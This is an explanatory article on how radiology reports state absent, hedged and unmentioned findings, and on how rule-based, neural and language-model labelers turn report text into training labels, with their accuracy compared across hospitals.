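# What models learn from human reports that mention absent findings

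## Why radiology reports say what is absent

In a radiology report, a radiologist, a physician who specializes in reading medical images, interprets an examination such as a chest X-ray or a computed tomography (CT) scan. The report goes to the clinician who ordered the examination and stays with the images in the patient's record. Hospital archives therefore hold many images paired with expert text, and researchers have used these pairs to train AI models for about a decade.

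In their reports, radiologists write down much of what they did not find, hedge some of what they did find, reuse standard sentences, and leave out some visible things. A model trained on these reports learns the habits along with the medicine. Knowing why radiologists have these habits helps in understanding how the habits affect a model.

Stating absences is about as old as radiology. In May 1896, William J. Morton, a New York doctor, wrote to a colleague about what an abdominal X-ray showed. He mentioned all the visible bones and the absence of kidney stones (Brady, 2018, *Radiology reporting*).

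### The parts of a report

Most radiology reports include an indication, a findings section and an impression. The indication is the stated reason for the examination. The findings section describes individual observations about the image, called findings, such as fluid around a lung. The impression gives the radiologist's overall conclusion. *Components of a Radiology Report*, a short guide to writing reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital, lists "pertinent positive and negative findings" among a report's contents and links the impression to the indication. A pertinent negative is an absent finding that the radiologist states because it bears on the clinical question.

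Here is an invented report on a chest X-ray:

> Indication: Cough and fever for four days. Pneumonia?
>
> Findings: No evidence of pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion. Possible atelectasis at the left lung base. No pneumothorax.
>
> Impression: Small left pleural effusion. No evidence of pneumonia.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, a pneumothorax is air around the lung, and atelectasis is partial collapse of lung tissue. "No evidence of pneumonia" is the pertinent negative, since the clinician asked about pneumonia. "No pneumothorax" is a routine negative, which the radiologist includes in most chest X-ray reports even when nobody asked about it. "Possible" is a hedge, wording that leaves a finding uncertain. In this example, the heart is also mildly enlarged, but the radiologist did not write this down.

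Each finding has one of four statuses in a radiology report, which *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (Durugöl, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls present, absent, uncertain and unmentioned.

| Finding | Wording in the report | Status | On the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | "Small left pleural effusion" | present | visible |
| Pneumonia | "No evidence of pneumonia" | absent | not visible |
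| Pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | absent | not visible |
| Atelectasis | "Possible atelectasis" | uncertain | unclear |
| Enlarged heart | none | unmentioned | mild |

In the last row, the patient's ribs are intact and the report doesn't mention them, so "rib fracture" is unmentioned. The enlarged heart is also unmentioned, although the patient has one. A reader can't tell from the text which of the two findings is present.

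### Why radiologists write down absences

The most direct reason a radiology report mentions an absent finding is that the person who requested the imaging asked about it. If the question is whether the patient has pneumonia, for example, "no" is a useful answer. Under a practice parameter of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a request for imaging should include the relevant signs and symptoms, and a specific question can help. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) adds that a well-defined question may let the radiologist offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list.

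Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, measured how strongly the question shapes the text. They took a large public collection of chest X-ray reports and ran a labeler over it, a program that turns report text into a status for each finding on a list. For each condition they set aside the reports where it was present or uncertain, and computed

$$\frac{N_{\text{absent}}}{N_{\text{absent}} + N_{\text{unmentioned}}}$$

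once for the reports whose indication named the condition and once for all the others. The ratio is roughly the share of patients without the condition whose radiologist took the trouble to write so. For pneumothorax it was 42.7% when the indication named it and 9.1% when it did not. For pneumonia the two figures were 25.0% and 8.9%, and for fracture 14.0% and 0.3%. Of the thirteen conditions, only an enlarged heart showed no significant difference (6.2% against 5.8%).

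This comparison is observational, and patients suspected of having a pneumothorax differ in other ways from patients who are not. Still, the gap runs in the same direction for every condition and is often severalfold, which is hard to explain if the clinician's question plays no part. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the consequence for a model with a normal chest X-ray, which fits "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and "No radiographic evidence for pneumonia" equally well. The difference between the two sentences comes from the indication, not the image.

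A clinician's question does not explain why the invented report says "No pneumothorax." Radiologists include routine negatives like this mostly to show that they looked. Brady reviews several surveys on this. In a 2009 survey, only 31% of hospital consultants outside radiology thought "normal examination" was a sufficient report, and family doctors in a 2010 survey complained that such a report left them unsure which organs the radiologist had examined. In a 2011 survey, half of the referring clinicians thought that a radiologist might not have looked at a feature if the report did not mention it. Slightly over half of the radiologists expected clinicians to assume this.

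Later surveys support this, though they are small or local. In *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, a survey in rural medicine, 63% of clinicians and 43% of radiologists agreed that leaving out an organ implies that the radiologist did not look at it closely, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 112 of 144 clinicians wanted the report to address every organ system, normal or not. But clinicians sometimes prefer a short report. In a 1995 survey that Brady cites, the most popular report for a normal chest X-ray was the single word "normal" if the patient had no chest symptoms, while doctors preferred detail if the patient did have symptoms.

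Radiologists meet the demand for negatives, sometimes mechanically. An editorial in Applied Radiology, *Making a case for concise narrative radiology reports*, recounts one radiologist's advice to list four irrelevant negatives because they make the report look more complete. The editorial itself recommends one or two pertinent ones. As early as 1983, a radiologist whom Brady quotes complained of reports that recite the regional anatomy as "lip service, unaccompanied by appropriate eye movements." This complaint matters for training because a written "no pneumothorax" is normally evidence, but not proof, that a radiologist checked for one.

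Legal protection is another motive. A report formally commits the radiologist to an interpretation, and Brady notes that in 1997 poor communication was the fourth most common primary complaint in malpractice suits against US radiologists. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, observe that radiologists who found no problem may still include speculative statements to avoid legal trouble. For example, a report may warn that small lesions can be obscured on images taken without contrast. Such a warning mentions lesions without indicating whether the patient has any. The evidence for the legal motive is weaker than for the others because it rests on what radiologists write about their profession rather than on a count.

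Finally, many negatives come from reporting software. Dictation software lets a radiologist start from a stored template, with the same headings in the same order for every patient and often with sentences for normal findings already filled in. According to *TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), institutional committees or professional societies agree on these templates through a lot of manual work, so the templates vary between institutions. Radiologists also repeat negatives out of habit, without any software. In the Applied Radiology editorial, a resident who was asked about a phrase that kept appearing in their reports answered, "Because that was reported on the previous fourteen chest studies."

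### How common negation and boilerplate are

The classic count of negated findings is *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001). It used a simple negation detector on 42,160 clinical reports of ten types, which more than two thousand physicians at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had dictated in July 2000. Depending on the type of report, between 39% and 83% of clinical observations were negated, and radiology reports had more negation than other types. Across all the reports, 98% of mentions of pneumothorax were negated, as were 95% of mentions of fracture, 76% of pleural effusion and 75% of pneumonia.

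Physicians who checked a sample of 813 negations agreed with the detector on 97% of them. Chapman and colleagues did not measure how many negations it missed, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

Other counts are lower, mainly because they measure different things. Weng and colleagues annotated 6,000 reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan and found that 39% of important diagnostic keywords, and 15% of all words, were inside negations or speculation that did not relate to an abnormality. They had selected the reports by searching for words such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax", so the sample is not random. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.485 negative mentions per report in their training set, against 1.35 positive ones. But their labeler tracks just fourteen categories, including "No Finding", which counts as a positive mention. Their averages also imply that the "No Finding"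 reports, 41.3% of the training set, contributed almost no negative mentions. The count therefore leaves out the most normal patients, whose reports one would expect to list many absent findings.

For CT, Durugöl and colleagues give the number of training scans in which each finding is present or absent, in a dataset of 23,469 chest scans:

| Finding | Scans with status present | Scans with status absent |
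|---|---|---|
| Thickened wall of the esophagus | 61 | 18,832 |
| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | 1,553 | 17,781 |
| Pleural effusion | 2,797 | 13,314 |
| Lung nodule | 7,043 | 3,376 |

The esophagus is the extreme case. Radiologists deny a thickened wall in about 80% of the scans and report one in roughly one scan out of 400. Nodules, by contrast, are neither reported nor denied in more than half of the scans. The most common statements indicate that an abnormality is absent without using a grammatical negation. For example, "normal trachea" is present in 20,687 of the scans, about 88%. A program that looks only for words like "no" and "without" will miss these statements.

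The wording of the reports is as uniform as their content. In the Pittsburgh reports, seven phrases accounted for 90% of all negations. "No" alone introduced 63% of the negations in chest X-ray reports, and "no evidence" another 27%. Brady lists "no evidence of" among the expressions that weaken a report's certainty, so the line between absent and uncertain is not sharp even for human readers. Durugöl and colleagues also found that 59% of the sentences in the validation reports of their chest CT dataset appear word for word in at least 50 training reports. The figure could be quite different in other datasets, since house styles differ, but it supports their comparison of a report to a checklist. More than half of these sentences would fit many other patients, whereas an ordinary caption describes what is special about an image.

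### Datasets, uses and measures

Five public datasets supply most of the examples in this field:

- MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports. Nguyen and colleagues warn that its test set is unlike its training set, with about half as many negative mentions per report.
- CheXpert is a chest X-ray dataset whose labels come from reports; its original release had the labels but not the reports.
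- CT-RATE pairs chest CT scans with reports. It is the source of the table and the 59% figure above, and its benchmark covers 18 findings.
- Merlin does the same for abdominal CT, with 15,309 training studies, 5,125 test studies and 30 findings.
- ReXGradient-160K is a newer collection of 160,000 chest X-ray studies with reports.

Researchers train on the reports in three ways. They can extract labels, so that the invented report becomes "effusion: yes, pneumothorax: no", and train an image classifier on those values. Someone then has to decide what number to assign to "possible atelectasis". They can train a model to match each image with its own report and not with other patients' reports, although "No pneumothorax" is also true of most other patients. Or they can train a model to write the report from the image. This model has to produce "No evidence of pneumonia" even though its input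 may not include the question that the sentence answers. Researchers want to generate reports automatically because of radiologists' workload. *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites British figures for 2023, when the radiology workforce grew by 6.3% and demand for CT and MRI reporting grew by 11%.

A few measures recur in the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pleural effusion, and a model flags 120 patients, 80 of them correctly.

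- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the finding whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom it leaves alone: 860 of 900, or about 96%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. Here it is 0.73.
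- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff for flagging. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, or 50 and 100 where authors use percentages.

Precision depends heavily on how common a finding is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had an effusion, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and about 44 false ones, a precision of 15%.

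All of these measures need a reference label for whether each patient has the finding. An image label comes from radiologists who examine the image to label it, and a report label comes from the report's text. For the patient in the invented report, the two labels differ on the heart because the report doesn't mention its mild enlargement. If researchers treat that omission as "absent", a model that correctly detects the enlargement is scored as giving a false alarm.

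## Extracting present, absent and uncertain findings from report text

To turn a report into training labels, a program has to locate each mention of a finding and then determine whether the finding is present, absent or uncertain. Locating the mentions is easier. The invented report mentions pleural effusion, pneumonia, atelectasis and pneumothorax. A program that only searched for these names would label all four as present, although the radiologist described only one as definitely present.

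On real reports, ignoring negation can make most of the positive labels wrong. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *NegBio*, took a program that recognizes medical terms but ignores negation and ran it on part of OpenI, a public collection of 3,851 chest X-ray reports. Only 13.8% of the findings it labeled as present were correct. They attribute this largely to pneumothorax and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). The whole collection contains only 22 cases of pneumothorax, so most mentions of the word were presumably routine statements that it was absent.

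Researchers first labeled findings as present, absent or uncertain with hand-written rules, then with neural networks trained on the rules' output, and more recently with large language models. Newer methods have mostly replaced the rules, but MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert still come with the labels the rules produced, and several newer labelers were trained on those labels.

### NegEx and its word window

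NegEx comes from the Pittsburgh group that counted negated findings in hospital reports. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, wanted something that a hospital could set up quickly, without software for analyzing grammar. For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. A separate program marks the findings in the sentence.
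2. NegEx searches the sentence for 35 phrases that contain or resemble a negation.
3. Ten of these are pseudo-negations, such as "not rule out" and "gram negative". They look like denials but don't deny the finding, so NegEx ignores them.
4. The other 25 are triggers. If at most five words separate a trigger from a finding, NegEx labels the finding as absent. Most triggers come before the finding ("no evidence of pneumonia"), and a couple, such as "unlikely", can come after it.

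NegEx correctly labels three of the four findings in the invented report. "No evidence of" comes directly before "pneumonia" and "no" directly before "pneumothorax", so it labels both absent. There is no trigger near "pleural effusion", so it labels the effusion not absent. But those are its only two labels, and "possible" isn't a trigger, so the possible atelectasis gets the same label as the definite effusion.

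Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients, in which physicians had judged 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases. NegEx found 77.8% of the absent ones, and 84.5% of its "absent" labels were correct. An older program at the same hospital treated everything from a negation to the end of the sentence as absent, instead of using a word window as NegEx does. It found 88.3% of the absent findings, but only 68.4% of its "absent" labels were correct.

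NegEx's overall specificity of 94.5% is inflated because half of the test sentences contained none of the negation phrases it searches for, so it could not wrongly mark a finding in them as absent. In the other half, its specificity was 82.5%.

Three triggers ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the correct labels, which helps explain why such a short list works. "Not" was much less reliable, and only 58% of its labels were correct. In "This is not the source of the infection", for example, the patient does have an infection. "Versus" was wrong all 16 times, because a phrase like "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt about both. The physicians had marked 164 of the 1,235 mentions as ambiguous, a label NegEx could not assign. Chapman and colleagues concluded that a more complete program would need to model uncertainty.

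### ConText and NegBio

A fixed window can be too long as well as too short. In "No pneumothorax but small left pleural effusion", only four words separate "no" from "pleural effusion", so the 2001 version of NegEx would label the effusion as absent.

ConText (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007), which builds on NegEx, handles this sentence correctly. By default, a trigger applies to everything after it in the sentence, but a termination term such as "but" or "however" ends its scope early. Triggers that follow the finding apply backward. *ContextD*, a paper on a Dutch adaptation, gives the example "viral infection is ruled out", where "ruled out" applies back to the start of the sentence.

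ConText also uses triggers to decide whether a condition is recent, historical or hypothetical, and whether it belongs to the patient or to someone else, such as a parent. On 90 emergency department reports with 1,620 mentions, its precision and recall were both 97% for negation, but 74% and 67% for historical conditions. Some historical conditions had no trigger, and the word "history" can refer to years or a few days.

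We can't tell from the 97% alone how much the longer scope helped. Chapman and colleagues point out that they had also switched to a different type of report and a fixed list of 55 conditions, and that other software had already resolved some negations before ConText ran.

NegBio replaces word distance with grammar. Peng and colleagues use the following phrase to show why this helps:

> clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion

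Six words separate "clear" from "pleural effusion", so a five-word window includes the pneumothorax and stops just before the effusion. (The original NegEx list had no entry for "clear" either, so someone would have to add it first.) NegBio instead runs a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence and links each word to the word it depends on. In this structure "disease", "pneumothorax" and "effusion" all depend on "clear" through the word "of":

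```
clear --of--> disease
clear --of--> pneumothorax
clear --of--> effusion
```

NegBio starts at the finding and checks whether the grammatical links around it match a known pattern. One pattern labels a finding as absent if it depends on "clear" through "of", so the length of a list of findings no longer matters.

Later versions of NegEx extend the window to the end of the sentence, which would also fix this phrase but causes errors in others. One clinical note describes a patient who "is not terribly cooperative and he is difficult to keep focused". NegEx applied "not" to the rest of the sentence and labeled the difficulty as absent, although "not" grammatically applies only to "cooperative".

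Peng and colleagues compared the two programs on four datasets, scoring findings labeled as present on the first two and findings labeled as absent on the other two.

| Dataset | NegEx precision | NegBio precision | NegEx F1 | NegBio F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenI (chest X-ray reports) | 77.2 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 87.3 |
| ChestX-ray (900 reports) | 82.8 | 94.4 | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| BioScope (977 radiology reports) | 70.6 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 95.9 |
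| PK (116 general clinical documents) | 95.1 | 98.4 | 93.1 | 93.3 |

The reported average gain is 9.5% in precision and 5.1% in F1. A plain average over the table is higher, at about 13 and 6.5 points, so the reported averages may be weighted differently across datasets. Either way, most of the improvement is in precision, and F1 hardly improved on general clinical text.

Grammar explains only part of NegBio's advantage over NegEx. NegBio also has patterns for uncertainty, which stop a hedged finding from counting as present. Without them, its F1 on OpenI fell by 7.4% in relative terms to about 81, roughly equal to NegEx's. On ChestX-ray the drop was 2.5%, and NegBio still scored higher than NegEx.

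Radiologists often write long phrases without verbs ("No definite pleural effusion seen, no typical findings of pulmonary edema"), and the parser handled these poorly.

### The CheXpert labeler

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a three-stage labeler for 14 categories: twelve abnormalities, "Support Devices" such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding".

The first stage, mention extraction, searches the text for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled by hand. The second stage, mention classification, assigns a status to each mention. It applies some of the uncertainty rules first, then the negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". The uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" runs first and labels the pneumothorax as uncertain. Otherwise,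 a negation rule that matches "exclude" followed by a finding would label it as absent.

The third stage, mention aggregation, combines all mentions of the same finding into one label:

$$
\text{label} =
\begin{cases}
\text{present} & \text{if at least one mention is positive} \\
\text{uncertain} & \text{if no mention is positive and at least one is uncertain} \\
\text{absent} & \text{if every mention is negative} \\
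\text{blank} & \text{if there are no mentions}
\end{cases}
$$

This gives a sensible answer for "No right pleural effusion. Small left pleural effusion", since the patient does have an effusion. But a single false positive mention overrides any number of correct denials elsewhere in the report.

Irvin and colleagues ran the labeler on the impression only. In the invented report, the impression repeats just two of the findings, so the choice of section changes the labels:

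| Finding | Label from the impression | Label from the findings section |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | present | present |
| Pneumonia | absent | absent |
| Pneumothorax | blank | absent |
| Atelectasis | blank | uncertain |
| Enlarged heart | blank | blank |

The hedge and the routine negative both disappear, although the radiologist wrote them down. MIMIC-CXR has the same problem. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, also used the impression for the 83% of reports that had one. A blank label therefore means that one section didn't mention the finding, and the rest of the report may well mention it.

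To test the labeler, two radiologists annotated 1,000 Stanford reports by hand. Pooled over all categories, its F1 was 0.969 for detecting mentions, 0.952 for negation and 0.848 for uncertainty. An earlier labeler from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did worse on every task, especially uncertainty. For uncertain pneumothorax, for example, the NIH labeler's F1 was 0.167, compared with 0.762 for the newer one.

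Johnson and colleagues then compared the CheXpert labeler with NegBio on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that a radiologist had labeled under the same guidelines. These reports came from another hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. NegBio used the CheXpert phrase lists, so the two programs differed only in how they classified mentions. The table shows these scores beside those from Stanford.

| Finding | CheXpert, negation F1: Stanford | CheXpert, negation F1: Boston | CheXpert, uncertainty F1: Stanford | CheXpert, uncertainty F1: Boston | NegBio, uncertainty F1: Boston |
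|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.511 | 0.582 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.762 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| Consolidation | 0.981 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.214 | 0.529 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.962 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.207 | 0.169 |
| Pneumonia | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.817 | 0.473 | 0.507 |

Scores for negation mostly held up on the Boston reports, with edema as the main exception, but scores for uncertainty fell. Most of the Boston figures for uncertainty are based on fewer than 20 cases each, so the individual values are rough, but pneumonia had 62 uncertain cases and its score still fell from 0.817 to 0.473. NegBio, the older program, did better than the CheXpert labeler on four of these five findings. The CheXpert labeler's extra uncertainty rules probably fitted the way Stanford radiologists hedge.

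### CheXbert

Hand-written rules miss wording that their writers did not anticipate, and radiologists don't have time to label enough reports to train a neural network. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) combined labels from rules with labels from radiologists. It started from a version of BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, that had already been trained on biomedical abstracts and clinical notes. The network labels each finding as present, absent, uncertain or blank.

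The network first learned to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output on about 190,000 reports. Smit and colleagues then trained it further on the 1,000 Stanford reports that radiologists had labeled. To add variety, they translated each of these reports into German and back, which produced a paraphrase with the same labels.

They tested it on the 687 Boston reports. For each finding they computed F1 separately for the three statuses and weighted the results by how often each status occurred:

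$$
F1_{\text{finding}} = \frac{n_{\text{present}}\,F1_{\text{present}} + n_{\text{absent}}\,F1_{\text{absent}} + n_{\text{uncertain}}\,F1_{\text{uncertain}}}{n_{\text{present}} + n_{\text{absent}} + n_{\text{uncertain}}}
$$

CheXbert's average score over the 14 categories was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeler. A radiologist scored 0.805 against a second radiologist's labels, only slightly higher than CheXbert.

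A plain BERT trained only on the rules' output scored 0.755, about the same as the rules themselves. It scored 0.705 when trained only on the radiologists' labels and 0.775 when trained on both. The biomedical pretraining and the paraphrases accounted for the rest of the gain.

Even the network trained only on the rules' output sometimes avoided the rules' mistakes. It recognized "cannot be entirely excluded" as a hedge, although no rule covered this wording, and it handled misspellings such as "cariomegaly". But it also made a new error, labeling edema as uncertain in "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", probably because of the "and/or".

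CheXbert assigned 131 more labels correctly than the rules did on the Boston reports. Of these, 46 were uncertain findings, 45 were absent ones, only 11 were present ones, and the rest were blanks. So it improved mainly on the statuses that a simple word search gets wrong.

However, the weighted score can hide errors on uncertain findings. According to Johnson and colleagues, 226 of the 687 reports mention pneumothorax, which is described as absent in 179 of them and uncertain in 8. A labeler could get all eight uncertain cases wrong and lose less than four points.

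### Language models as labelers

A large language model can label a report from a written instruction, without any labeled examples. On the Boston reports, the best of these models have so far only roughly matched CheXbert.

In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) trained a small model with about 464 million parameters to output a status for each finding. On the 687 reports, it reached an average F1 of 0.901, against 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the CheXpert labeler. The difference from CheXbert was not statistically significant. The CheXbert and CheXpert scores are about a tenth higher than those Smit and colleagues published for the same reports, presumably because the two teams averaged differently, so it's only safe to compare labelers within one paper.

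Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters that also copies out the sentence supporting each status, so that a person can check it. They had no new expert labels for training. CheXbert labeled 22,000 reports, and a larger language model proposed the supporting text. On 685 of the Boston reports, the result scored 89.8 for status, against 94.8 for CheXbert, its teacher. (This score is the plain average of F1 for present, absent and uncertain, so each status counts equally.)

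Training made a large difference here. The same 3-billion-parameter model scored only 52.2 when Yu and colleagues gave it an instruction and one worked example instead of training it. A related 72-billion-parameter model, prompted the same way, scored 4.0 to 9.6 points lower than the small trained model across three test sets.

Yu and colleagues chose models that hospitals can run on their own computers, because hospitals often can't send patient reports to an outside company. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are not an upper limit on what language models can do.

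Other comparisons favor language models somewhat more. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, published in January 2025, tested six language models on five CheXpert findings. Their average F1 ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.94 for a BERT model trained for the task. In *Who labels best?*, a 2026 comparison on CT reports about pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), language models matched or exceeded rules, and a hybrid that applied the rules first did best. All of those reports came from one hospital network and followed one template, which is close to the best case for rules in radiology.

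Accuracy figures are harder to find for newer commercial models. *Med-AR* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert reports, after comparing how often seven language models agreed with each other. *Med-AR* notes that this agreement does not establish accuracy, since all seven can make the same mistake. The instructions also allowed only "present" or "absent" as labels, with no option for uncertain findings.

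Models show a similar weakness in other languages when a finding is not clearly present. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a language model labeled German reports on X-rays of the arm and hand, but found only some of the uncertain cases that people had identified.

Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026) worked on Japanese CT reports in *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*. To avoid using patient data, they had GPT-4.1 write about 3,100 artificial reports and a smaller model label every sentence as background, a positive finding, a negative finding or a continuation of the previous sentence. They trained several models on these and tested them on 280 real reports from seven institutions, which radiologists had labeled. Accuracy was 94–95% on artificial reports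 and 78–81% on real ones. For one of the models, almost none of this drop came from wrongly labeling sentences as positive findings, since those labels were right 95.7% of the time on artificial reports and 95.2% on real ones.

### Wordings that still cause errors

Many of the known errors come from a few types of wording. Smit and colleagues list cases where the CheXpert labeler went wrong:

| Wording in the report | CheXpert labeler | Correct status |
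|---|---|---|
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | fracture present | absent |
| "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" | enlarged heart present | absent |
| "interval removal of PICC lines" | support device present | absent |
| "mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" | enlarged mediastinum absent | uncertain |

(A PICC line is a thin tube that runs through a vein in the arm to the large veins near the heart, and the mediastinum is the space between the lungs.) CheXbert labeled the last three correctly, and the network trained only on the rules' output had already labeled the fracture correctly.

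The fracture example is a problem of scope, like the long lists that NegEx cuts off. NegEx can also extend a negation too far. In "no cyanosis and positive edema", it applied "no" to the edema as well. Making "and" a termination term would not help, because "and" can also join two absent findings.

Resolved findings are difficult to label because the text may contain no negation. In "The pleural effusion has resolved", the labeler must interpret "resolved" as meaning that the effusion is now absent. If it doesn't, it counts the mention as positive, and the aggregation rule lets that mention override a clear "No pleural effusion" later in the report.

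Phrases about change cause a different problem. "No change in pleural effusion" contains "no" two words before the finding, so the 2001 version of NegEx would label the effusion as absent, although the sentence implies that the patient has one. ConText lists "no increase" as a pseudo-negation for this reason. Even if a labeler ignores the "no", a reader can't tell from "no change in heart size" whether the heart is enlarged without knowing what the earlier image showed. Irvin and colleagues label "heart size is stable" as uncertain. This uncertainty differs from that in "possible atelectasis", because the radiologist may know how large the heart is.

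Some errors on double negation reflect disagreement about the correct label. Peng and colleagues reason that the two negatives in "cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions" cancel out, so they count the phrase as a positive finding that NegBio misses. Irvin and colleagues treat "cannot exclude" as a sign of uncertainty. A labeler that follows one convention will score badly on a test set that follows the other, even if it parses every sentence correctly.

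Reports can deny a finding or express doubt about it without a trigger word. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) adapted the rules to German in *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler* and had to add separate lists of phrases like "Herz normal groß" (heart of normal size), which deny a finding without a negation. Even with these lists, F1 for denials of an enlarged heart was 0.627 on 900 reports, compared with 0.981 for pneumothorax. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) notes that rule-based labelers recognize explicit markers of doubt such as "possibly" but often miss doubt that a radiologist expresses through an opinion or a statement about causes.

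### Accuracy at another hospital

The comparison between Stanford and Boston suggested that uncertainty labels transfer badly. Yu and colleagues tested this more directly, with three sets of reports that people had labeled by hand:

- 685 Boston reports with labels that follow the CheXpert conventions.
- 350 Boston reports with labels that follow the conventions of MAPLEZ, a different labeler. Here, for example, "uncertain" explicitly includes findings that the radiologist only describes as stable.
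- 200 reports from the NIH, also with MAPLEZ labels.

The first three score columns show F1 for detecting present findings, and the last three show the average F1 over the three statuses.

| Labeler | Present: Boston, CheXpert labels | Present: Boston, MAPLEZ labels | Present: NIH, MAPLEZ labels | Status: Boston, CheXpert labels | Status: Boston, MAPLEZ labels | Status: NIH, MAPLEZ labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
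| CheXpert labeler | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 43.3 | 49.5 |
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| ChestPheNoT, 3 billion parameters | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, instruction and one worked example | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 47.6 |

Detection of present findings declines relatively little across the sets. CheXbert, for instance, loses about six points between the first set and the NIH reports. Its status score falls by 38 points, 28 of them between the first and second sets, which come from the same hospital but use different labeling conventions. The samples differ, so this is not an exact breakdown, but it suggests that much of what looks like poor transfer between hospitals is disagreement about what counts as absent or uncertain.

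The systems for which Yu and colleagues reported results by status did worst on uncertain findings in all three sets, and this caused the decline. On the NIH reports, they also applied a stricter test, which counted a finding only if the model gave the right status and quoted text that another language model judged sufficient to support it. ChestPheNoT passed this test for 81% of present findings, 27% of absent ones and 12.5% of uncertain ones. The 72-billion-parameter model was no better on uncertain findings, at 11%, and slightly better on absent ones, at 33%. Some of these failures may be due to the quoted text or the judge rather than a wrong status.

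A research team training on its own hospital's reports can therefore trust "present" labels more than "absent" or "uncertain" ones. Published F1 scores from Stanford or Boston are a poor guide to the accuracy of "absent" and "uncertain" labels, so the team would have to decide what "stable" and "cannot exclude" should mean, then label a sample of its own reports by hand.

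## What models learn from hedged findings

After a labeler marks "possible atelectasis" as uncertain, researchers have to decide what an image classifier should learn from it. They could treat the atelectasis as present, treat it as absent, or discard the label. The best choice depends on what radiologists mean when they hedge.

### What a hedge can express

Sometimes a radiologist sees a faint shadow at the base of the lung and can't tell whether it is real. In other cases the shadow is obvious but the diagnosis is uncertain, because atelectasis and pneumonia can look alike on an X-ray. If the report contains "opacity, which may represent atelectasis or pneumonia", something abnormal is definitely there.

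Radiologists also hedge for reasons that have little to do with the patient's lungs. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists legal caution, softening the impact of a finding, and leaving room to reinterpret a condition that is still developing. *The rules of actionable reporting* says there is evidence that defensive hedging doesn't protect radiologists from liability. Some hedges are just habit. In The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016), a radiologist recalls "cannot exclude" as the verbal tic that most annoyed their supervisor.

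*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* suggests how much doubt comes from wording alone. Of the original CT reports for suspected appendicitis, 15.5% were indeterminate. The share fell to 12.0% when reviewers compared the wording with fixed thresholds for certainty, without looking at the scans again.

Radiologists also hedge some findings far more than others. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used 1,473 annotated reports from MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists had hedged 48.7% of mentions of pneumonia and 37.8% of mentions of atelectasis, but only 2.2% of mentions of an enlarged heart and 1.2% of mentions of pneumothorax. Pneumonia is partly a clinical diagnosis, so an X-ray often can't confirm it or rule it out without other information about the patient.

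### What probability a phrase conveys

Slides from the ACR reproduce a scale that the radiologists Panicek and Hricak proposed for standardizing these phrases:

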